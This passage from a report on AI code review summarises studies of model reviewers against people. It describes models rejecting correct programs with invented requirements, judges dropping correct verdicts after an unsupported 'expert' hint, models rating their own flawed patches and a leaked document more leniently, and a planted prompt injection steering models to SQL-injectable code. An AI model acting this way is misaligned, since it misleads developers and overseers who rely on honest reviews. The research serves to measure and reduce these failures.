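| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The third prompt produced more overcorrection than the first for all five models on all three collections. Adding only a request for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but Mistral more lenient.

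Stricter prompts reduced false acceptance in most cases, but they also led to many more rejections of correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 defective programs with the first prompt and almost none with the third, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. Half the programs in the experiment were defective, which is probably a far larger share than in a typical queue of pull requests. If 10 changes in 100 were defective, a reviewer with GPT-4o's error rates on MBPP would reject about 42 changes with the first prompt and 89 with the third. In both cases, only about 10 of the rejected changes would be defective.

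Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by the main reason given. In 48 percent, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input that would show the failure. It invented a requirement in 14 percent, reported a nonexistent boundary mistake in 13 percent, and misread the requirement in 12 percent. Complaints about style or speed were rare. False boundary claims are hard for an author to spot because they resemble real findings. For example, the comment "This should be greater than or equal to" is right about the delivery charge but wrong about the refund function's `amount > limit`. The author can tell false claims from real findings if the model has to name a value at which the program breaks the rule, such as an order of exactly 50 euros.

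Explanations can also contradict the verdict. Gemini's did 147 times, and in 88 percent of those cases it accepted the program while describing a defect in it. An automated process that reads only the verdict would miss those findings. When models correctly rejected a defective program, their explanations described the symptom correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but matched the recorded type of defect in only 38 to 75 percent of cases. The lower figures may understate how well the models understood the defects. In the paper's example, the explanation correctly identifies the condition that ends a loop too early, but counts as a mismatch because it calls this missing logic instead of a wrong value.

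These rates won't carry over to a current review tool, because the models are old, the programs are short, and some requirements may be ambiguous, which would make a few of the "wrong" rejections defensible. The figures also seem to vary between runs, since the paper gives Claude's overcorrection rate on HumanEval with the third prompt as 36 percent in one place and 46 percent in another. Saher (2026), in *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance*, compared newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with SonarQube, a conventional code scanner. The models had higher recall and F1 on both security vulnerabilities and signs of poor design, but their results still depended on the prompt and were not always repeatable.

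### What running the code adds

Jin and Chen tested a remedy for overcorrection that makes use of the reviewer's proposed fix. When the model rejects a program, a filter runs both the original and the fixed version on the collection's tests, and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The outcome decides what happens to the rejection:

- If both versions pass and produce the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
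- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix has broken a working program, and the filter again accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the collection's tests alone and has the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

Average overcorrection across the five models fell from 55 to 16 percent on HumanEval, 69 to 29 percent on MBPP and 51 to 24 percent on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose in most cases, typically by one to three percentage points.

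A team should expect less, because the filter used the collections' own reference tests, and few pull requests come with tests that good. For example, the refund function's three tests each use a new order. If the extra tests do the same, the faulty function and a correct repair will produce identical outputs, and the filter will overturn a correct rejection. It would be safer to let a rejection stand whenever the reviewer can produce one input on which the program breaks a stated requirement.

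Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI had people assess review comments on recent changes to popular open-source programs. GPT-5 found many important problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the repository and run code, and training a model specifically for review improved the results further. The researchers added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from running the code.

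Anthropic sells a more thorough review, described in *Find bugs with ultrareview*, in which a group of agents works in a cloud sandbox, an isolated computer where they can't damage the team's systems. According to the documentation, the system independently reproduces every finding before reporting it. A review typically takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs 5 to 25 dollars, and by default a branch can have at most 500 changed files and 8,000 changed lines. The page gives no accuracy figures. Reproducing findings should improve precision, but it can't catch a defect that no agent proposed.

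### High marks for tidy code

Models can also be too lenient. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on a model that scored 54 code directories from 1 to 5 for qualities such as readability and robustness. One directory contained a service that kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The model gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. The model also gave an overall score of 4 to an interface component that never closed its event subscriptions, while the expert gave it 2.

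A third directory had working passwords hardcoded, and its error handling silently discarded every error. The model scored it 4 and called the error handling defensive. It had evidently read the relevant lines and understood what they did but mistook a flaw for a strength, so telling it to read more carefully is unlikely to help.

Wahi tried several remedies and measured how often the model's score matched the reference score exactly. With the original instructions, the scores matched 46 percent of the time. Wahi rewrote the instructions four times, adding stricter definitions, extra verification steps and upper limits on the scores of code with known kinds of defect, but agreement stayed between 43 and 46 percent. Wahi then had the model write its reasons before its score, without changing the scoring criteria. Agreement rose from 43 to 52 percent, and the average error fell from 0.72 to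 0.57 points.

The model now matched 28 of the 54 scores, up from 23 in the previous round and 25 at the start. Engineers had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model adjusted to agree with them had scored the other 39, so the gain is mostly in agreement with another model. The gain also doesn't show whether the model became less lenient towards code like the leaking service. Still, the change takes very little effort to try. It is also relevant to Jin and Chen's results, because their prompts all asked for the verdict first. Their experiment shows what happens when a model has to justify a verdict it has already given, but not whether reasoning first would reduce overcorrection.

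The model that scored the directories did not necessarily write them. Models' leniency towards their own code is a separate problem, studied in other experiments.

### Verdicts that follow a hint

A reviewer model often reads claims about a change alongside the change itself. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested how twelve kinds of irrelevant cue affect a model's choice between two answers to a programming task, one of which was correct. In most of the tests, the researchers added a note about the first answer, such as a claim that it was a refined revision. They ran each pair in both orders, so the note sometimes favoured the correct answer and sometimes the wrong one.

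For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the "refined" note raised accuracy on code-writing tasks from 68 to 77 percent when it described the correct answer, and lowered it from 75 to 65 percent when it described the wrong one. The average across the two positions stayed at about 71 percent, because the note only moved the model's choices towards the answer it described. Other notes, such as one calling an answer long and detailed, made the model less likely to choose that answer. A larger commercial GPT model was also susceptible, and its accuracy in judging tests fell from 77 to 63 percent when a note mentioned rich formatting and trivia. Zhao and colleagues recommend running comparisons in both orders and varying the wording, which exposes such biases but does not remove them.

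Those models judged by reading, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can check the facts for themselves are harder to sway. The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models. Each judge received the full record of an agent's work, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers took the majority verdict of three runs. They then repeated the three runs with one added sentence telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

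The sentence contained no evidence, yet it overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one example, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the "expert" and failed the agent. In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then abandoned it. The open models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. The Claude judges' reversals were slightly more common when they took more steps to investigate, though harder cases may explain some of that.

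Judges changed their verdicts less often on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source programs, than on some of the other tasks. The researchers suspect that its executable tests helped, but did not measure this. Of the five sets, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to code review and the only one on which a false claim of success did more damage than a false claim of failure. This suggests that the greater risk for a team reviewing pull requests is accepting faulty code, for instance when the description says that a senior colleague has already checked everything.

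In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, a hint that stated a certain kind of error was present influenced the judge far more than one that told it to check for the error. The statement had more effect when it was attributed to a domain expert, and when it used "definitely" rather than "might". In a review pipeline where one agent verifies other agents' claims, "Check whether two refunds can exceed the payment" should therefore bias the verifier less than "this function allows refunds above the payment", although the experiment did not involve such a pipeline.

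Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. They also counted helpful reversals, in which the judge corrected a wrong verdict when the hint contradicted it.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
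| Second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harm, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right without a hint. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 items and the hint always contradicts it, the judge loses about 14 correct verdicts and gains 6 without the warning, compared with 4 lost and 2 gained with it. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of hint it had to counter, so it may work less well against other kinds.

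About a third of the corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped the first time, which is a reason to show it part of an earlier review. A team could pass on the questions an earlier reviewer raised but leave out the conclusion, to direct the second reviewer to the same points without suggesting an answer.

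## Human and model reviewers compared on real projects

The experiments described so far tested people and models on different code, so their detection rates do not show which kind of reviewer finds more problems. Open-source projects allow a closer comparison because people and models review changes to the same programs, and the public record shows how the developers who wrote the changes responded to the comments.

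### What people and models comment on

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation starts with a comment on particular lines of a pull request. AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit started 56 percent of them, and people started the rest. Fewer than 3 percent concerned code written by an agent, so the study mostly compares how AI agents and people review code written by people.

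The researchers sorted the opening comments into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft. More than 95 percent of the agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect, and very few asked questions or passed on knowledge of the project. About half of people's comments suggested improvements. People also asked what a change was for or why it was made, as in "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Such questions made up 31 percent of their comments on a colleague's code and 17 percent of their comments on code written by an agent. Another 4 to 6 percent of people's comments passed on knowledge of the project, such as where to find an existing setup file.

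A question can expose a defect the reviewer hasn't identified. A reviewer who asks why the subtraction has disappeared from the refund function doesn't need to know the shop's rule about repeated refunds, because the author has to look it up to answer.

Agents also wrote much more. When reviewing code written by people, they averaged 29.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per line, against 4.1 for human reviewers. The researchers read 100 comments and found that agents and people named similar problems and proposed similar fixes. The agents' comments were longer because they included severity labels, summary titles, citations of linter rules and lists of other files to update.

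At least 85 percent of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment. Code authors may still have acted on these comments, since they can change the code without replying.

### Which suggestions authors adopt

On GitHub, a reviewer can attach replacement code to a comment, and the author can commit it directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code, the change survived, and the pull request was merged. The last row for each group below is the study's total multiplied by its rate.

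| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Number adopted | about 330 | about 5,500 |

The paper emphasises the rates, which clearly favour people, but agents contributed as many adopted suggestions as people did, and about 17 times as many that concerned defects. That ratio exaggerates the agents' advantage, because people attached replacement code to only about a fifth of their comments and the count omits every defect they described only in words. Still, authors accepted thousands of repairs from agents, though they received six defect suggestions for each one they adopted.

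Some of the other five were probably useful as well. The researchers examined 383 rejected agent suggestions that had received a reply. In 29 percent the suggested code was wrong, and in 24 percent the developer fixed the problem another way. One agent warned that a missing prefix on a name would break the build, and a developer replied that the build had no problem. The agent could have discovered this by running the build before commenting. Most of the agents' comments received no reply, so these percentages may not hold for the suggestions that nobody answered.

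Code authors adopted human reviewers' suggestions most often when those suggestions drew on knowledge of the project, accepting 76 percent of them. For example, one reviewer told the author that a class had a new name and that the old name was kept only for compatibility.

Zhong and colleagues also measured 3,382 adopted suggestions with 111 code metrics, six of which differed significantly between people and agents. Agents' suggestions added an average of 0.22 statements, compared with 0.11 for people's. They also raised cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, by about 0.1, while people's suggestions left it almost unchanged. The researchers regard this as a risk to maintainability. But one extra branch in every ten suggestions is a small increase, and a repair often needs a branch. For example, restoring the missing check to the refund function would add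 a condition and improve the program.

### The same changes, scored with tests

In those 300 projects, people and agents may have commented on different pull requests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares them on the same ones. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, starts from comments that people made on real pull requests. GPT-5.2 turned each suitable comment into a test that fails on the code the reviewer saw and passes on the version the author revised in response. To score a review tool, the researchers run it on the original change and give its comments to a coding agent, which revises the code without seeing the test. If the revised code passes, the tool's comments have led to the fix the human reviewer wanted.

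The researchers began with 1,313 human comments. They removed those that no test could check, such as praise and requests for clarification, and then those for which GPT-5.2 failed to produce a working test. Finally, they removed comments about problems that the coding agent could not fix even when it had the comment. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests. The filtering also guaranteed people a score of 100 percent, so that score does not measure how well people review.

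| Tool | Comments made | All 234 tests passed | The 42 tests that run the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

At least one of the four tools passed in 97 of the 234 cases, or 41.5 percent. This was nine percentage points higher than the best single tool, but running all four meant reading more than 3,500 comments.

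Only 42 of the tests run the program and check its behaviour. Three of the tools each passed 16 of these, and Codex did so with about a quarter as many comments as Claude Code. The other 192 tests mostly check the source text for particular features, and a tool can fail them even if it noticed the problem. In one pull request, a human reviewer saw that a database field limited to 200 characters could run out of space and asked for a type without a limit. Claude Code also objected to the limit, but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. It failed because the test required the unlimited type. This is a fair way to measure whether a tool recommends the right repair, but it understates how often the tools noticed the same problems as people.

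The tools did best on functional errors and on robustness, which covers corner cases and unexpected input. They did worst on design and documentation. On maintainability they passed 8 to 27 percent of the tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that functional and robustness errors are often visible in the changed code itself, while judging design requires knowing conventions that a project may never have written down.

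### What a benchmark of human comments leaves out

Suppose a change contains ten defects. A person finds five of them, and a model finds six, including two of the person's five. The person's recall is 50 percent and the model's is 60 percent. If researchers then build a benchmark from the person's comments, it will list only the person's five defects. The person scores 100 percent on it, and the model scores 40 percent because the four defects that only it found are not counted.

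A model's score on such a benchmark equals its true recall only if it is as good at finding the defects that people miss as the ones they catch. The c-CRAB results give some reason to doubt that it is, since the tools and the people concentrated on different kinds of problem. The bias can also favour models, as with OpenAI's recall figures, which are based on an earlier model's findings.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that c-CRAB gives no credit for additional findings. They had two annotators read 92 comments from the four tools on six randomly chosen pull requests, with access to the whole repository. The annotators judged 77 of the comments (84 percent) useful, meaning that they identified a valid problem or suggested an improvement. The share ranged from 78 to 94 percent across tools. The sample cannot show how many defects people had missed, because it covers only six pull requests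 and a suggested improvement need not concern a defect. Still, the results show that a tool with a low c-CRAB score may be producing mostly useful comments.

Authors in the 300 open-source projects adopted only 17 percent of agents' suggestions, far below the 84 percent figure for useful comments. An annotator judges whether a comment is right, while an author also has to decide whether acting on it is worth the time. Differences in tools and projects may also explain part of the gap.

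The 5,500 adopted repairs are the larger piece of evidence in the models' favour. In each case, an agent reported a defect in a pull request and the author changed the code in response. The data do not show whether a person would have caught the same defect a day later. To find out, researchers would have to have people and models review the same changes, then check both sets of reviews against a complete list of the defects, which none of these studies had.

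### Instruction files for coding agents

The lowest scores for model reviewers come from a study of files that contain instructions for coding agents. Many projects now keep these instructions in a file with a name like `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. They are written in ordinary prose and cover which commands to run, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In 72 percent of them, no reviewer made a substantive comment on the instructions. Most of these changes were part of a larger pull request, and reviewers often commented only on the code.

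The researchers found 139 pull requests in which an AI had written an instruction file and both a person and a model had reviewed it. In 109 of them (78 percent), the person raised at least one substantive concern that the model had missed. This count does not include concerns that the model raised and the person missed.

Yang and colleagues then ran three coding agents' review functions on 446 pull requests, with the full repository available, and checked how many of 1,912 verified concerns from human reviewers the agents also raised. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, raised 75 (3.9 percent), Claude Code 62 (3.2 percent) and Codex 25 (1.3 percent). Together they raised 132 distinct concerns (6.9 percent). Two human judges compared the reviews and counted a match only when they could quote a passage from the model's review that made the same point.

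People were most often concerned that something an agent would need was missing, such as a command or a prerequisite. They also asked whether a rule was true, whether it was out of date and whether it should exist at all. Models wrote more about formatting, broken links and contradictions with other files. None of the three model reviewers raised any of the 38 concerns about invented content. One file referred to a folder that did not exist. A person objected, but OpenCode listed the description of the folder structure among the file's good points.

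Yang and colleagues' experiment does not establish their view that this limit comes from the task itself and would also apply to better models. They used each product's standard review, which its developer designed for code, and almost a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. A reviewer prompted for instruction files might do considerably better. The benchmark also has the same bias as c-CRAB, because it consists of concerns that people raised.

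The results should not be applied to code. A reviewer can work out or test what a program does, but no test can show that a sentence of advice is necessary. Yang and colleagues make this point and cite higher scores for reviews of code, including 73 to 77 percent for the strongest tool on another benchmark. The gap between that figure and c-CRAB's 32 percent suggests that a tool's score depends heavily on how the benchmark's makers chose the defects and what they counted as finding one.

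### Open-source projects before and after they adopted model reviewers

Benchmarks cannot show what happens when a team relies on a model every day. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It divided each project's history into three eras. In the first, no language model took part in reviews. The second began with the first review by a model that commented on changes, and the third with the first review by an agent that could also look up the rest of the code and run tools.

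The study measured review time as the days from opening a pull request to the decision on it, per thousand lines changed. In the 46 percent of projects that adopted model reviewers gradually, this fell from 8.5 days in the first era to 6.0 in the third. In the 32 percent that took up agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. The remaining 22 percent already had a model reviewing nearly every pull request in the second era. Their review time started at 5.4 days and did not change significantly.

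Decision time per line also falls when changes get longer but decisions take the same time, which complicates the comparison. Agents took part in reviews of larger changes more often than in reviews of small ones. But the share of very large changes stayed about level across the eras, so longer changes probably do not explain the whole improvement.

The researchers had no data on defects, so they measured quality through six "review smells", signs of a poor process such as a change of more than 500 lines or a pull request without a description. In the second and third eras, 69 to 76 percent of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one smell, compared with 78 to 94 percent of those that a model took part in reviewing. Almost all of the difference came from a smell called "review buddies", in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A model that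 reviews every pull request for a team meets this definition automatically. The study is decent evidence that decisions became faster, but it does not show whether reviews became better or worse at finding defects.

One of its observations is relevant to quality. When an agent opened the review, or several agents took part, they usually posted a summary of the change, and a person then replied with a single short comment. One person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. Automation bias would do the most harm in this situation, because the person seems to have judged the summary as much as the code.

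### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a software company with several hundred engineers. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI, and its developers had reached the target.

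The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
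| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in the share of pull requests reviewed by people was in reviews with written comments. People still commented on more pull requests than before, because there were so many more of them, but the number with no human review grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

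If this had let many more defects through, developers would probably have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one declined slightly. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there.

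He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. Reverts reflect only defects that somebody notices soon and chooses to undo, not those that developers repair in place or that customers live with. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times, which could mean that quality declined. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

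The decline in reviewers' attention affected all pull requests, not just AI-written ones. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

Public repositories show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a rate that had held steady since early 2024. The rate for pull requests that did show traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to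 46 percent for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people had written with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. For code that people wrote without AI, the study found the reverse, which is presumably what maintainers would want.

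### Atlassian's reviewer

Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, built a review agent and used it on its own code. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, describe the deployment in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*. The agent drafts comments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second model call checks them for factual errors, and a smaller model removes those that developers are unlikely to act on. According to Atlassian, the agent reviews the code first, and a human reviewer then decides whether to accept each suggestion.

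ZenML's *AI-Driven Code Review Agent Reduces PR Cycle Time by 30.8%* (2026) summarises a year's use of a code review agent in more than 1,900 repositories. The agent's comments led to a change in the code 38.7 percent of the time. Median pull request cycle time fell by 30.8 percent, and people wrote 35.6 percent fewer review comments.

Human comments may have fallen because the agent made the ones people would otherwise have written, which would save their time without weakening the review. Or people may have looked less closely because the agent had already reviewed the change. Only a count of the defects that reached users could distinguish between these explanations. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people also commented on a smaller share of changes, but pull requests took longer overall, probably because there were three times as many of them.

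After improvements to the filter, Atlassian reported that 40 to 45 percent of the agent's comments led to code changes, compared with about 45 percent of people's. In the 300 open-source projects, the adoption rates were 17 percent for agents' comments and 57 percent for people's. The results differ partly because Atlassian counts any code change that a comment leads to, while the open-source study counted only changes that resembled the suggested code. Atlassian's filter also raises the agent's rate directly, because it learns from past comments which ones developers act on and drops the others. The filter cannot raise recall, and may lower it if developers tend to ignore some kinds of real defect.

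The filter also depends on the code it learned from. When Atlassian extended the agent to all its repositories, it had to retrain the filter on about 53,000 comments, instead of the original 10,000, to bring the rate back to about 40 percent. A team that buys a review tool should therefore measure how often its own developers act on the comments, because the vendor's figure comes from different code.

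### Which defects each kind of reviewer catches

The table below combines these comparisons with the experiments on people from earlier sections. Where it favours people, the evidence comes largely from problems that people had reported, so it reveals more about what models miss than about what people miss. The studies disagree on how often models comment on missing or weak tests. The tools in c-CRAB did so more often than people did, while the agents in the 300 projects hardly mentioned them. Product settings may explain the difference. For example, Anthropic's reviewer ignores missing tests by default.

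| Type of problem | Who catches it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case or unexpected input | Models raise it more often; people miss many | One of the tools' best categories in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues; 52% of developers found a planted corner-case bug |
| Wrong behaviour that passes the checks | Both catch some and miss many | Another of the tools' best categories for Zhang and colleagues; people resolved 39% of silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues |
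| Security flaw | No clear difference | Similar share of comments from tools and people, according to Zhang and colleagues; people found far more when told to look, according to Braz and colleagues |
| Missing or weak test | Disputed | More comments from tools for Zhang and colleagues; more from people in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* |
| Poor fit with the rest of the design | People | Low pass rates for all four tools, according to Zhang and colleagues |
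| Hard-to-maintain code or broken project convention | People | Tools passed 8 to 27% of maintainability tests for Zhang and colleagues; authors adopted 76% of people's suggestions that passed on project knowledge in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* |
| Change with an unclear purpose | People | Questions made up 17 to 31% of people's comments and almost none of the agents' in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* |
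| Gap or invention in an instruction file (not code) | People | The best tool raised 27 of 648 concerns about missing content, and no tool raised any of 38 about invented content, according to Yang and colleagues |

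## Whether a model can review its own code

Suppose the web shop's developer asks the agent that changed the delivery charge to check its own work. The agent could overlook the mistake at exactly 50 euros for three separate reasons:

- It is still in the conversation in which it wrote the code, and goes easy on what it has just done.
- It prefers code in its own style, wherever it comes across it.
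- It can't see the error, whoever wrote the code.

Each problem needs a different remedy. If the model is lenient because of the conversation in which it wrote the code, a new conversation should fix that. If it prefers its own style, the preference would remain in a new conversation, so the team would have to use a different reviewer or remove the style from the code. If it can't recognize the error, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a failing test.

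In this report, same-session review means that the writer model reviews its code in the conversation where it wrote the code. Fresh-session review means that the same model reviews the code in a new conversation, without that history.

### How the conversation affects the rating

Self-attribution bias is the tendency of a model to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for this bias by having them rate code patches in three formats. In the baseline, the user started a new conversation with a message that contained the patch and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" format, the same patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote a patch and rated it in a single response.

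The researchers had models write patches for open-source problems from SWE-bench and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two passing patches are rated 9 and 7, and two failing ones 8 and 3. The passing patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

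AUROC doesn't depend on the score a team requires for approval. It also stays the same if a model rates every patch one point too high, because the order of the patches doesn't change. It falls only when failing patches move up the ranking relative to passing ones.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where the patch came from a user. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the patch was in GPT-5's own turn. Out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1 in the wrong order in the baseline and 8 to 11 in the other two formats. Its ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of passing ones. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in these formats.

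In another test, on security, the researchers added comments to the source files that looked like notes from a maintainer and steered the model towards insecure code, such as database commands open to SQL injection. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment, so every approval was a false acceptance. In one setting, self-attribution bias made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

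In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself in the conversation. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated code did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why stating authorship changed little

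Khullar and colleagues also left the patch in the user's turn and changed only its stated author in the prompt. They attributed it to the model itself in one version, to a different model in another, and to no named author in a third. Each model's average scores for the three versions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

Placing another model's patch in the reviewer's own turn also had little or no effect in most of the code tests. The large shifts came when the model had written the patch itself and the conversation showed it doing so. A patch labelled "you wrote this" still comes from a user asking for a review, whereas in the other formats the model has already given the patch as its answer. Khullar and colleagues compare this to a commitment that influences later judgment, though they did not establish the mechanism.

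This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A team that tests its reviewer on stored patches from people or other models may see excellent results in every format, then worse results when the reviewer judges code it has just written.

Tsui found a related effect in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tested fourteen open-source models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The benchmark placed the same error either in the model's own output or in outside input. Of the errors that the models could correct in outside input, they left an average of 64.5 percent uncorrected in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models evidently could correct many of these errors but weren't doing so. The tasks included mathematics problems but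 not code review, so the percentages don't indicate how many bugs a model would miss in its own pull request.

The experiments by Khullar and colleagues were also simpler than a long coding session, in which an agent may write, test and revise for hours. They show that the bias exists and that a new conversation avoids it, but they don't measure how large it is in everyday work.

### Whether models prefer their own style

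The style of a single patch stays the same wherever the patch appears, so style cannot explain why its rating changes with its position. A model might still choose its own code over someone else's in a new conversation, which is called self-preference.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, first tested whether models recognise their own code. Five models solved short Python problems, and the researchers then asked each model, one solution at a time, whether it had written the code. A model's score was the average of the share of its own solutions that it claimed and the share of other models' solutions that it said it had not written, so always giving the same answer would score 50 percent. Scores ranged from 49 to 58 percent. GPT-5 never claimed a solution as its own in 1,668 attempts.

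Some models appeared to do better when they had to pick their own solution from a pair. GPT-5 chose correctly 82 percent of the time when paired with Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer solution would have been correct 98 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions were usually shorter, was correct only about 30 percent of the time in each pairing. Most of the models seemed to pick the longer and better documented solution as their own.

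In a further test, models judged which of two solutions was better without being told which model had written either. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clear preference for its own work. It chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither, chose Haiku's 63 percent of the time on the same pairs. Haiku's preference was about as strong on problems where both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so better code did not explain the difference.

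The researchers then removed comments, explanatory text and type annotations from all the solutions and gave local variables neutral names. The programs' test results didn't change, but Haiku now chose its own solution 48 percent of the time and Gemini chose Haiku's 49 percent of the time. The apparent self-preference had been largely a preference for documented code. Haiku showed the same preference when it judged two other models' code. When only one solution had documentation, Haiku chose it 76 percent of the time.

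A reviewer's preference for well-documented code can do harm no matter who wrote the code. The faulty refund function is better documented than the version it replaced, so a reviewer with Haiku's preference might favour it even if a person had written it. A team that suspects this can have the reviewer judge a few changes with and without their comments and see whether the verdict changes.

Most of the judges were small or fast models, and the solutions they compared for style averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so stronger models reading longer code might recognise more. A classifier trained to identify authors still did better than chance on most pairs after the style had been removed, so some identifying cues remained. A model could respond to such cues without being able to report them, which may also explain how self-attribution bias can be strongest for a model's own patches even though models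 can't identify their own code.

### Whether a fresh session finds more defects

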